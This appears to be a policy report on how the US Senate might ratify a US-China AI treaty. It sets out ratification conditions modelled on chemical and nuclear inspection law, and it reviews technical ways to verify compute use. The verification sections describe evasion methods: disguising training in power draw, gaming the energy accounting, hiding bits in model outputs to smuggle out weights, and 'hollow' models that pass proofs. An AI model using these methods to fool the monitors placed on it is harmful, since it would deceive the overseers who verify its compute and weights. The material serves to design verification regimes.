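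Even if the 77% figure were well documented, it would not measure support for most of what a senator has to decide. People who say yes to a "strong international AI treaty" have not necessarily agreed to Chinese inspectors in American data centres, a ban on certain research or slower progress in medicine. Opponents would raise these drawbacks during a ratification campaign, and support could fall as a result. A more useful poll would describe the same treaty with and without such drawbacks, and report Republican voters' answers separately.

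Voters may pay little attention to a treaty, as happened with New START. Kreps and colleagues cite a Pew survey from December 2010, just before the vote, in which a majority of Americans supported the treaty, but 52% had heard only a little about it and 31% nothing at all. A senator who voted against the majority had little reason to expect voters to punish them. Kreps and colleagues leave voters out of their model partly for this reason.

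AI gets more public attention in 2026 than New START did in 2010, and an AI treaty could become an election issue, but there is little sign that AI decided the last election. In Alaska, Peltola campaigned on the cost of living, and CBS News also pointed to high fuel prices and an unpopular war in Iran. After his re-election as leader, Schumer promised legislation on "costs, chaos, corruption".

The eleventh Republican also has to consider his own voters. A senator from a safe Republican state may worry less about the general election than about a primary challenger who accuses him of trusting China. Broad but mild support for the treaty does not protect him from that charge, but an endorsement from Trump or a respected China hawk might. He could also be more open to a treaty shortly after an election than shortly before one. The Senate voted on New START in the weeks after the 2010 midterms,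 when senators had the most time before the next campaign.

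## Protecting company models during inspection: the record of chemical and nuclear inspections

If senators let foreign inspectors into American data centres, companies will want to know what would stop them from taking the companies' models. The Senate faced a similar problem in 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention was about to open American chemical plants to a new international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide to the treaty's effects on industry, lists the loss of trade secrets first among companies' concerns, ahead of legal liability, trade effects and compliance costs.

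The U.S. Senate (1997) consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention with 28 conditions, several of them written to protect private firms, after months of bargaining with the administration. One supporter of the treaty counted 33 proposed conditions in the Congressional Record. Negotiators had agreed on 28, and the Senate struck the other five. Clinton (1997), in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, described the resolution as having "unusual breadth and scope" and promised to implement it. The treaty's supporters could therefore accept the protections for companies, which makes those protections a good starting point for guessing what conditions the Senate would attach to an AI treaty. No senator seems to have drafted AI versions of them, so the wordings suggested here are only illustrations.

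### What inspectors may take away

The Senate's condition 18 required the president to certify, before ratifying the convention, that no sample collected in the United States would go to a laboratory abroad. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998) wrote the same rule into law and let the plant's owner or operator decide whether the company's staff or the inspectors would take the sample.

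The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspectors to send samples to approved laboratories in other countries. The Senate called its rule against this a condition, but it was in effect a reservation because it narrowed what the United States would do under the treaty. The convention prohibits reservations to its articles, but the Senate used its first condition to assert a right to attach them.

In an AI treaty, the equivalent rule would protect model weights:

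> Before depositing the instrument of ratification, the President shall certify that no inspector may copy model weights or remove them from a facility, and that any analysis of weights will take place in the United States on equipment under American control.

Senators would almost certainly ask for protections like these. Negotiators would do better to write them into the treaty itself, which would protect both countries' companies and make a reservation unnecessary.

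The comparison with chemicals understates how much a company could lose. A rival chemist can learn from a sample what a plant makes, and its impurities may give some hints about how the plant makes it. The rival still needs a factory, raw materials and considerable know-how to profit from the sample. Someone who copies a model's weights has the whole product. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive that an inspector could carry in a pocket. The thief would need chips to run it, but could skip the research, the data collection and the training run.

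A limits treaty would make stolen weights even more valuable. If an American company owned the best model trained before the ban, a Chinese competitor could no longer lawfully catch up by training its own. Copying the American model would be the only quick way to match it.

A rule about where analysis happens is also weaker for software than for chemicals, because anyone with a network connection can send weights abroad. An AI rule would have to control the inspectors' devices too, perhaps by requiring inspectors to leave their own computers outside and use machines that both governments had examined. Each side would then worry that the other had tampered with the machines. Engineers are working on checks that need no access to the weights, and senators might insist on those.

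Chemical inspections are a closer precedent for the risk that a company's methods will leak. An inspector who spends weeks in a data centre may learn how a company connects its chips or organises a training run, and he will remember it even if he is barred from copying anything. At the recent rate of algorithmic progress, a leaked method that advanced a rival by one year would save it about two-thirds of the computation needed for the same result.

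The 1998 law partly addressed this by barring inspectors from examining financial, pricing, personnel, patent or research data unless the convention required it. Senators could copy this list almost word for word for a testing treaty. It would fit a limits treaty badly, because the MIRI draft prohibits some kinds of research, and inspectors who could not look at research data would have trouble telling whether a company was breaking that rule.

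### Who may enter

The convention lets a country object to individual inspectors. In the 1998 law, the U.S. Congress told the president to give "great weight" to a reasonable belief that a person had links to terrorism, had committed what would be a felony in the United States, or would pose a risk to the country's security or "economic well-being". No court can review his objection. An FBI agent must accompany every inspection team, but staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not. Congress presumably wanted to keep inspections from turning into searches for pollution or safety violations. AI companies might similarly ask to keep out antitrust officials, or anyone looking for copyrighted material in their training data.

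These rules screen inspectors one by one. For an AI treaty, some senators would probably want to screen by nationality:

> The President shall object to any inspector who is a national of a foreign adversary and would have access to a facility holding unreleased model weights.

A country in a treaty with 190 members can turn away some nationalities and still receive inspectors, but in a treaty between the United States and China, this clause would exclude all of the other party's citizens. China would surely respond by refusing Americans. The two governments could hire inspectors from third countries, but they would have to trust people whose loyalties and training they did not control. The MIRI draft emphasizes that each of the two powers should be able to verify compliance independently, and a nationality ban would remove much of that ability. Individual screening with no appeal would be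 easier to accept, provided that neither side used it to reject every inspector the other proposed.

### Consent and warrants

Under Condition 28, if a company refused entry, the government would need an administrative warrant for a routine inspection. A challenge inspection, made at another country's request, would require a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

Under the 1998 law, the government first asks the plant's operator for consent, which the operator may withhold "for any reason or no reason". That wording is still in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code. If the operator refuses a routine inspection, officials give a judge an affidavit showing, among other things, that the site falls under the convention and that the OPCW selected it by the proper procedure. If the affidavit is complete, the judge must promptly issue a warrant. For a challenge inspection, officials need evidence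 that someone has probably broken the law.

Much of this follows from the Constitution. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court applies it to businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a case about workplace safety inspections, the Court held that inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner objects, but that a judge can issue one based on a neutral inspection plan, without evidence of a crime. The Court has made exceptions for a few closely regulated trades, such as selling firearms, but AI development has no comparable history of regulation. A treaty cannot remove these rights, so a Senate condition requiring warrants for routine visits would add little to existing law. The demand for criminal probable cause before any contested challenge inspection may have gone further than the Constitution required.

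An AI condition could keep the same division:

> If an operator withholds consent, the United States shall obtain an administrative warrant before a routine visit to a data centre, and a criminal search warrant based on probable cause before a challenge inspection.

Warrants for chemical inspections cover single visits with fixed start and end dates, and for most types of plant the law allows no more than one routine inspection per site each year. The testing treaty could probably work under these rules, since officials would know in advance which companies had to run tests and when. The limits treaty would have more trouble, because Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous access to the chips at first, partly so they can tell whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one.

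Congress could create a longer warrant for AI, or it could require companies to consent to inspection before they get permission to train. But the 1998 law prohibits requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right as a condition of getting a federal contract or "any benefit" from the United States. If senators copied this rule, a company could argue that a training permit is a benefit and that the government cannot require consent to inspection in exchange for it.

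Challenge inspections would be harder still. Suppose China suspects that a warehouse in Texas holds an undeclared cluster of 200 chips, and the owner refuses entry. To get a warrant, American officials would have to show a judge probable cause to believe that a crime had taken place there. Congress would therefore first have to make it a crime to keep an undeclared cluster. China could not apply for the warrant itself, and its evidence might come from a spy it did not want to expose.

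The penalties would need to change too. Under the 1998 law, a company that obstructs an authorised inspection faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day, or about $9 million a year. That would be a minor expense for a company with a secret training run worth billions. People who knowingly obstruct an inspection also face up to a year in prison, which might deter managers more.

### Who pays for a leak

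A company whose secrets leak through an inspection may have a constitutional claim to compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be such property. Monsanto, a chemical company, had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides. From 1972 the law promised to keep trade secrets in such data confidential, until Congress changed it in 1978 to permit more disclosure. The Court found that disclosing data submitted between those years could be a taking, but that Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted afterwards, because it knew the new terms.

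A company's secret weights would very likely count as trade secrets, but published weights would not. The rest of the decision gives companies a reason to lobby for an explicit promise of confidentiality, because they have a stronger claim if an inspector breaks such a promise. Their claim might be weaker if a law specified in advance exactly what inspectors would see.

The Senate's remedy, in condition 16, was to put financial pressure on the inspecting organisation, the OPCW. If an OPCW employee deliberately disclosed an American company's confidential information and caused a financial loss, the president had 30 days to notify Congress. He then had 270 days to certify that the OPCW had lifted the employee's immunity from prosecution and lawsuits. If he could not, the United States would withhold half of its annual contribution until the immunity was lifted or the company was satisfied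 with the outcome. Another condition capped the regular contribution at $25 million before inflation, so the United States could withhold at most about $12.5 million a year. That sum may have mattered to the OPCW, but it is tiny compared with the value of a leading AI model. If an AI treaty had no international inspectorate, there might be no contribution to withhold.

The U.S. Congress went much further in 1998. It treated the inspectors' actions as actions of the United States, so that a company could sue the American government for compensation. The company must give a year's notice, during which the government tries to get redress by diplomatic or other means. In court, the company has to produce enough evidence to suggest that an inspection exposed its secrets, and the government must then disprove the claim. An AI version could be much shorter:

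> The United States shall compensate an American company for losses it suffers when an inspector discloses its model weights or trade secrets without authority, and shall seek repayment from those responsible.

Companies would probably welcome this, and it would impose no new duty on China as long as the repayment clause bound only American officials. But a single leaked model could lead to a claim for billions of dollars, so senators who worry about public spending might want a cap or an insurance fund paid for by the industry.

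It would also be hard to prove where a leak came from. Under the 1998 law, judges must consider whether similar technology appeared elsewhere "a reasonable time after the inspection". In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that the closest Chinese company was about six months behind the American frontier. If a Chinese company released a comparable model six months after an inspection, the weights might have leaked through the inspection or been stolen by hackers, or the company might have caught up on its own. Because the government has to disprove a plausible claim, taxpayers could pay for thefts unrelated to the treaty.

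Congress also tried to deter foreign governments from helping inspectors leak business secrets. If a government knowingly does so, the president must impose sanctions for at least five years unless he certifies that national security requires a waiver. The sanctions include ending arms sales and aid, restricting exports and loans, and banning the country's airlines from landing in the United States. Several of these would have little effect on China, because it does not buy American weapons or depend on American aid. Losing landing rights would hurt China, but the United States would have to expect retaliation against its own airlines.

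### What the inspection reports could show

The 1998 law requires the president to report to Congress every year, in classified and unclassified versions, and these reports should contain the best evidence on whether the protections worked. They must include the number of inspections in the United States, the number of inspectors barred, the costs to American companies, any possible industrial espionage, and the identity of every party that claims to have lost trade secrets. Senators considering an AI treaty would have good reason to ask for all of these reports and to require similar ones in their conditions.

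Even a clean record would be limited evidence for AI. A company may never discover that a competitor learned something from an inspector, so claims could understate leaks. AI inspectors would also have access for much longer. For the less dangerous chemicals on the convention's lists and for other organic chemicals, the 1998 law assumes at most 20 routine inspections a year nationwide, and the convention normally limits each to 24 hours, for a total of 20 days of access. Inspectors stationed year-round in only ten data centres would have 3,650 days.

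### Keeping military and intelligence systems off limits

The 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests." The convention gives countries no such right. A country that receives a valid challenge must let the inspectors in, though it can restrict what they see. If China adopted the same rule as the 1998 law for an AI treaty, it could refuse entry to the sites that American intelligence agencies most wanted to check.

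The US Additional Protocol with the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, offers a more limited precedent. Additional protocols give the agency more information and wider access than its ordinary inspections do, but the American one has a national security exclusion. The United States can keep inspectors away from activities with direct national security significance and from associated places and information, and it decides when the exclusion applies. It can also use managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits on what inspectors may see, copy or take away. Site staff might cover equipment, turn off screens or choose the route through a building.

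When the Senate consented to the protocol in 2004, it required the president to certify several things about these protections before ratifying. He had to confirm that rules for the exclusion and for managed access would be ready, along with security training at sensitive sites, and that officials would assess how vulnerable those sites were to inspection. Congress passed the implementing law in 2006, and the protocol took effect in January 2009, almost five years after the Senate's vote.

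A delay like that would do more damage to an AI treaty. If algorithms kept improving at the recent rate, by the end of the delay a training run at the treaty's ceiling would match one that had needed about 180 times as much computation when the Senate voted. Supporters would therefore want the site assessments finished before the vote, or a deadline for them in the resolution of ratification.

Senators would very likely demand an exclusion for military and intelligence systems. In a testing treaty that covered only commercial models, it would do little harm. A limits treaty with a complete exclusion would fail to limit anything important, because an army could train whatever it liked in its own data centres, and a company could move its largest runs to a government site. A narrower clause might protect the secrets and keep the cap:

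> The United States may withhold from inspectors the content and purpose of military and intelligence computing. It shall still declare the chips that such work uses and accept an agreed check that no training run exceeds the treaty's limit.

Some senators would reject the second sentence, because the number of chips in a military data centre is itself sensitive. But without that sentence, neither country could be confident that the other was keeping to the cap.

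### Certifying that companies are not harmed

Condition 9 could be the most dangerous of the business protections to copy, although it looks the most modest. The president had to certify, before ratifying the convention and on 1 January of every year afterwards, that it was not significantly harming the legitimate business of chemical, biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms. The condition covered only harm from the convention's limits on Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents, mustard gas and ricin, and not harm from inspections. The certification was presumably easy to make, because few companies can have had much lawful business in nerve agents.

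A limits treaty would stop the largest AI companies from training their next models. No president could honestly certify that this did them no significant harm, and if the certification had to come before ratification, the treaty could never take effect. An opponent could propose the clause as a reasonable protection with a respectable precedent, and its supporters might not notice the problem until they had voted for it. They could accept a version confined to inspections:

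> On January 1 of each year, the President shall certify that inspections under the treaty are not significantly harming the legitimate business of American AI companies.

The U.S. Senate did not specify what would happen if the president could not make the certification about chemical companies. An AI clause without a penalty would mainly give companies a yearly chance to complain to Congress. That may be enough for a senator who wants to show he looked after a local employer.

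### Asking more of a partner: the Saudi nuclear agreement

Some senators now demand that Saudi Arabia accept the kind of inspections from which the United States keeps exemptions. On 22 July 2026 the two countries signed a 30-year agreement that would let American companies supply civilian nuclear technology to the kingdom, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican concerns*. In October, two Democrats, Jeff Merkley of Oregon and Ed Markey of Massachusetts, introduced a resolution to block it, according to Merkley's office in *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

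Gulf News' *Resolution aims to block US-Saudi nuclear pact lacking safeguards* explains that the resolution's sponsors want two safeguards that the agreement lacks. Saudi Arabia would have to promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and adopt the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Zengerle (2026), in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, quotes the sponsors calling the deal "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race" in the Middle East.

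The Senate had not yet voted on a resolution to block the Saudi nuclear agreement when ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026) appeared on 4 December. Congressional aides from both parties expected a close result. The resolution needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but the agreement can take effect after 14 December unless the House also votes against it, and Trump could veto the resolution. Opponents would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, whereas 34 senators can defeat a treaty. This is one reason a president with a contentious AI deal might look for a similar procedure.

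The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives a legal reason for treating the two countries differently. It recognises the United States as a nuclear-weapon state, so the United States accepts inspections voluntarily. Saudi Arabia has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and inspectors check that it keeps that promise. An AI treaty between the United States and China would instead set the same limits for both, and China would expect to receive any exemption that the Senate wrote for American companies or military data centres. Saudi Arabia also wants American reactors, which gives senators some leverage that they may not have over China.

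Most Republicans are expected to support the Saudi agreement without the Additional Protocol. John Cornyn of Texas argues that the IAEA could still do "elaborate monitoring", according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has called the inspection terms satisfactory. But John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, dismissed the idea that the Saudis would use the technology only for peaceful purposes as "an adorable thought". How much inspection senators demand seems to depend partly on which president made the deal. If Trump signed an AI treaty, the strictest demands for access to Chinese data centres might come from Democrats, who will have the votes in January to make them conditions.

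The Trump administration sent Congress two classified side letters with the Saudi agreement and has declined to declassify them, despite requests from several leading Democrats and two Republicans, Kennedy and Rand Paul of Kentucky. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, said that members of Congress should be suspicious of side deals to such a consequential agreement. An AI treaty would probably need some confidential annexes, for example on the layout of data centres or on which military sites inspectors could not enter. Senators would be likely to ask for certification that they had seen every annex, and the more exemptions the annexes contained, the harder it would be to persuade them that China was not getting the same exemptions.

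## Technical tests of inspection without access to model weights

Disputes over who may enter a data centre would matter less if inspectors could check compliance without handling a company's model. Engineers have proposed several ways to do this, and in 2026 some published measurements from real chips. The tests were small, and most used a single chip or a model far below the frontier.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors have to confirm both that the work a company declares is what really ran and that nothing else ran. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", which would combine the two checks. The company would list what every chip did, inspectors would verify the list, and the company would then show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

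The accounts would have to be very accurate. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 240,000 chip-hours a day. If inspectors verified 96% of them, the remaining 4% could perform about 1.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations in a day, which is more than the MIRI draft allows without approval.

### Counting chips and measuring power

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips immediately and install cameras to make sure none leave. This would mostly require inspectors' time, and the company would reveal the size and layout of its data centre but nothing about its models. Inspectors could also check a chip's rough location remotely by timing its responses to signals from servers in known places. That would save visits, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else.

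Counting chips does not show what they are doing. A power meter might, since every operation uses energy, but the amount varies a great deal. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements of between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip. Most of the variation came from the number format. Even within one common 16-bit format, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others. A cheat could run the declared work on numbers that need little energy, let inspectors assume it needed more, and use the difference for hidden work.

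Kimpson and colleagues derive a limit on how much work could be hidden, as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format:

β = min [ h × (r<sub>high</sub> − r<sub>low</sub>) / r<sub>hidden</sub> + b, γ × (1 − h) ]

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, r<sub>high</sub> and r<sub>low</sub> are the most and least energy a declared operation uses, and r<sub>hidden</sub> is the least energy a hidden one uses. The term b covers uncertainty about idle power, and γ is how much faster the hidden work's number format runs. The first expression is the energy available for cheating, and the second is the time.

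With r<sub>hidden</sub> = 0.51, b = 0.26 and γ = 2, both expressions come to about 1.16 when the declared work uses 42% of the chip. The meter therefore cannot rule out hidden work that exceeds everything the chip could have done in its declared format. Real schedules may never reach this worst case, but Kimpson and colleagues built one that hid 0.41.

Re-running the declared work to measure its energy use lowers the limit to 0.34, provided that inspectors know the chip's clock speed. They have no deployable way to find this out, and without it the limit stays near 1. With further assumptions about idle power and the kind of work a cheat would hide, the limit falls to 0.059. Nobody has extended the calculation to a whole facility. If the 0.059 limit also held for a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the hidden work could reach the treaty's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about two days.

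Power readings are better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one H200, a newer Nvidia chip. They could distinguish training, inference (everyday use of a model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. Training stands out because the chip periodically stops to update the weights, which briefly changes its power draw.

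They then tried to disguise training in four ways, and tested each disguise against a detector fitted to the other three. The detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. The fourth hid small updates to a few weights among long stretches of inference, and the detector caught between 48% and 88% of that training, depending on the model. A rule that flagged the dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

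*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) took the opposite approach, recording what permitted work looked like on one H200 and flagging everything else. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

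The monitor's weak point is the recording of permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 short stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor in one test missed all the training that ran alongside inference. It still recognised undisguised training, so a routine check would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors would therefore have to control what ran during the recording, and might need to see some of the company's code.

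A power probe may also reveal a model's design or weights. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that used physical signals from chips to recover the design and even the weights of neural networks. Their own detector worked almost as well when they cut the sampling rate from 10 million readings a second to about 40,000. A treaty could cap the sampling rate, though someone would have to test whether that protects the weights.

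### Re-running random samples

A more direct check is to repeat part of the training. The company saves the state of its model at regular intervals and gives inspectors a hash of each saved state, a short code that changes if the file changes but does not reveal its contents. The hashes commit the company to one account of the run. Inspectors then pick random segments, and a computer repeats each one from its saved starting point and compares the result with the state recorded at the segment's end.

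*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking research claims, selects segments using a random number generated only after the commitment, so the trainer cannot know which segments to prepare.

The hashes reveal almost nothing, but the re-run needs the starting weights, the training algorithm's internal state, the training data and the final weights. Scher and Thiergart would do the re-run in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak what it processes. They call this "a tall order", and it is still a proposal.

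To see the scale of the problem, suppose a company declares a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations for a model with 100 billion weights. On 1,000 H100s the run takes about 23 days. The company divides it into 100,000 segments of about 20 seconds each, but in some of them the chips were secretly doing something else. If the false share is p, then k random checks find at least one false segment with a probability of

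1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to records of network traffic and calculates that 3,200 checks would detect 0.1% misreporting with 96% probability.

In the example, each check needs about 1.6 terabytes (TB) from the company: 1.4 TB for the starting weights and algorithm state, at roughly 14 bytes per weight, and 0.2 TB for the final weights. The training text adds very little. For a 95% chance of catching the company, the requirements would be:

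| Hidden work (operations) | Share of the run | Segments re-run | Share re-run | Data leaving the company's servers | Time on 64 trusted H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>23</sup> | 10% | 29 | 0.03% | 46 TB | 2.5 hours |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 1% | 300 | 0.3% | 480 TB | 26 hours |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 0.1% | 3,000 | 3% | 4,800 TB | 11 days |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.01% | 26,000 | 26% | 42,000 TB | 3 months |

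The last row is slightly below what the formula gives, because inspectors would not check the same segment twice.

Catching hidden work at the draft's approval threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> would take only 0.3% of the run's computation. Secrecy is the harder problem, because each check sends out a complete copy of the model as it stood at that moment. A single sample from the last day of training reveals a nearly finished model, so cutting the number of checks from 300 to 29 would do little to reassure the company.

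A company could also record every segment truthfully but claim that its chips ran more slowly than they did, and use the leftover time for something else. The unsolved problems that Baker and colleagues list include estimating how efficiently a given job could run and detecting code and data designed to fool a re-run.

Even an honest re-run may not match exactly. *OVIG* (2026), another method for checking training, allows small numerical differences because bit-for-bit repetition is hard in software optimised for speed. Inspectors would have to decide how large a difference to accept, and a cheat could try to stay just within that limit.

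*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes what is probably the most developed system, tested on language models with up to 2 billion weights. The system takes a small fingerprint of the model at every update and replays a few updates at random. Training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. However, the system was built to check claims in research papers, and its practical version assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with a disguised program running on the trainer's own machines, which is not safe to assume about a government.

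### Monitoring and limiting network traffic

Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device would hash all the traffic, and the company would keep the originals in case inspectors asked to have some of them checked in a secure facility. The idea builds partly on the "digital perimeters" in a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues at Oxford's AI governance initiative. Each government would rely on its own processors and use optical splitters to see what the other's equipment was sending, so they would not need a chip that both trusted.

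No one has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it harder to smuggle out the results of secret training, but would not stop the training.

This kind of inspection would also leave a gap. AI outputs vary slightly for technical reasons, and a cheat could use these variations to hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token (a word or piece of a word). A data centre with 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the outputs exactly repeatable would close most of the gap, and Cankaya and colleagues report that some developers are close to doing so.

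Taps on the cables between chips could detect secret training more directly, but companies would risk exposing more because this traffic contains pieces of the model and its calculations. Baker and colleagues say it is still an open problem how to use such data to prove that a cluster ran only what its owner claimed.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler approach that needs no access to code. Inspectors would check that chips were connected in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and only slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger amount of data that chips exchange when training a model together. The company would reveal its wiring and accept less flexibility. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough, though better methods for training over slow links would weaken the limit.

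How well bandwidth limits work depends on where the treaty sets its ceiling. At the speeds assumed above, a group of 128 H100s could perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about two days, 10<sup>24</sup> in six months and 10<sup>25</sup> in five years. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found proposals to start regulating training at levels from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup>. Bandwidth limits would therefore work much better with a high ceiling than with the one in the MIRI draft. Smaller groups of chips would slow a cheat further but might be too small to run the largest models.

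### Secure hardware

Some chips can run a program in a protected area, called an enclave, and sign a statement of exactly which program ran. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how this could let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights and without showing the company the test. That would suit a testing treaty, because a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass.

The signature depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. If those secrets leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys used to certify them, the statements are worthless. A Chinese inspector would have to trust Nvidia, Intel or AMD, all American companies. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 Oxford survey which found that no single method gives enough assurance against a capable adversary who tampers with a chip's design or manufacture. Nobody can patch such a flaw after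 the chip is installed.

Enclaves are already on the market, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as better suited to checking a single chip than a full frontier training run. Baker and colleagues warn that owners may have to replace insecure chips. Replacing 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices.

An alternative is to attach a secure processor to each existing chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. In November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that the tamper-resistant equipment and monitoring software needed to trust a chip's own activity records did not yet exist.

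### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A company could prove, for example, that a certain training procedure produced the model behind a given hash, without showing anyone the weights or the data. No one would need to trust a chip or a jointly owned computer, so this method would be ideal if it were fast enough.

Cryptographic proof is currently too slow for frontier training. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), proving one small adjustment to an existing model took 17 to 31 seconds, although a laptop could check the proof in about eight milliseconds. Even proving that a model with a billion weights gave a particular answer can take hundreds of seconds, according to Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*.

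Proving a full training run is harder still. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove each update to a model with 10 million weights. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, each update to a model with 100 billion weights would take nearly three hours to prove, and a run of 100,000 updates would take about 30 years on similar equipment. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a much faster prototype that certifies the outcome of training, but its benchmarks used synthetic numbers instead of a real training run.

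Proofs also show only that the declared work happened, not what else the chips did. Kimpson and colleagues mention a 2026 attack in which a "hollow" model could, with little computation, pass a proof that it had produced an answer, so even a valid proof may not show that the chips were running the declared model.

### What could be checked under the Senate's likely limits

Suppose the Senate bans moving weights or training data abroad and refuses Chinese-made monitoring devices, and China responds with the same rules. The ban on moving data would rule out re-running samples in a neutral country. The trusted computer could instead be in the United States for American models and in China for Chinese ones. But if the host also controlled each computer, as senators would probably prefer, foreign inspectors would have little more than the host's word that the samples matched.

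Refusing to admit foreign devices could do even more damage. The current probe works because the inspecting side owns it, and the network design lets each side use its own chip so that they don't need one that both trust. If American inspectors could not bring their equipment into Chinese data centres, they would have to rely on Chinese readings, which most senators would want the treaty to avoid. Equipment from a third country might be a compromise, if neither government could tamper with it.

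| Treaty duty | Could inspectors check it under both limits? |
|---|---|
| Keep declared chips where they are | Yes, by counting them in person |
| Keep chips in small, weakly connected groups | Largely, by examining cables and network equipment |
| Run agreed tests before release | Partly, by watching the tests and repeating them on the released model |
| Keep an approved training run below the ceiling | Not reliably, without a computer that both sides trust |
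| Do no hidden training in a data centre used for inference | Not reliably, without the inspectors' own sensors |
| Do no prohibited research, and report incidents | Only through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence |

These answers assume that inspectors from the other country may enter. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often make up for missing technology. A Senate that restricted both people and devices would leave inspectors very few ways to check compliance.

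The testing treaty would be easier to verify without access to the weights. A foreign inspector could watch a company put the agreed questions to its model. If the company later released the model to the public, the inspector's government could ask the same questions again and look for large differences in the answers. This comparison would not prove that the tested and released models were identical, and it would not work for a model that the company kept for itself. Inspection would also show only that the tests took place. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in wording can alter the results considerably, and that the British government's AI institute does not think such tests can certify a system as safe.

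Senators could keep the ban on moving weights and training data and still leave room for sensors, with a narrower rule on devices:

> A foreign monitoring device may operate in an American data centre only if the United States has examined it and can read everything it transmits.

If China adopted the same rule, American inspectors could use their own power probes and network monitors in Chinese data centres. The host's engineers would want to take each device apart first. To guard against tampering, inspectors could bring several identical devices, let the host choose one at random to dismantle, and install one of the others. The host would have to accept a device it had not examined, so the clause would need to allow inspection by sample.

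## Keeping chip export controls: evidence from bills and votes in Congress

Many senators would want an AI treaty to leave American chip export controls alone. Congress has spent more than a year writing bills about those controls, so there is better evidence for this demand than for most others.

On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, admitted to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting his company's chips into China. He also had to explain an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that American officials have investigated over smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican: "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut." Trump still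 supports Huang, and *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang* (Alabama Public Radio, 2026) called the extent of Republicans' break with the president at the hearing startling.

### Three bills in the defence package

Negotiators from the House and Senate were then finishing the annual defence bill, and they had agreed to put three chip measures in it.

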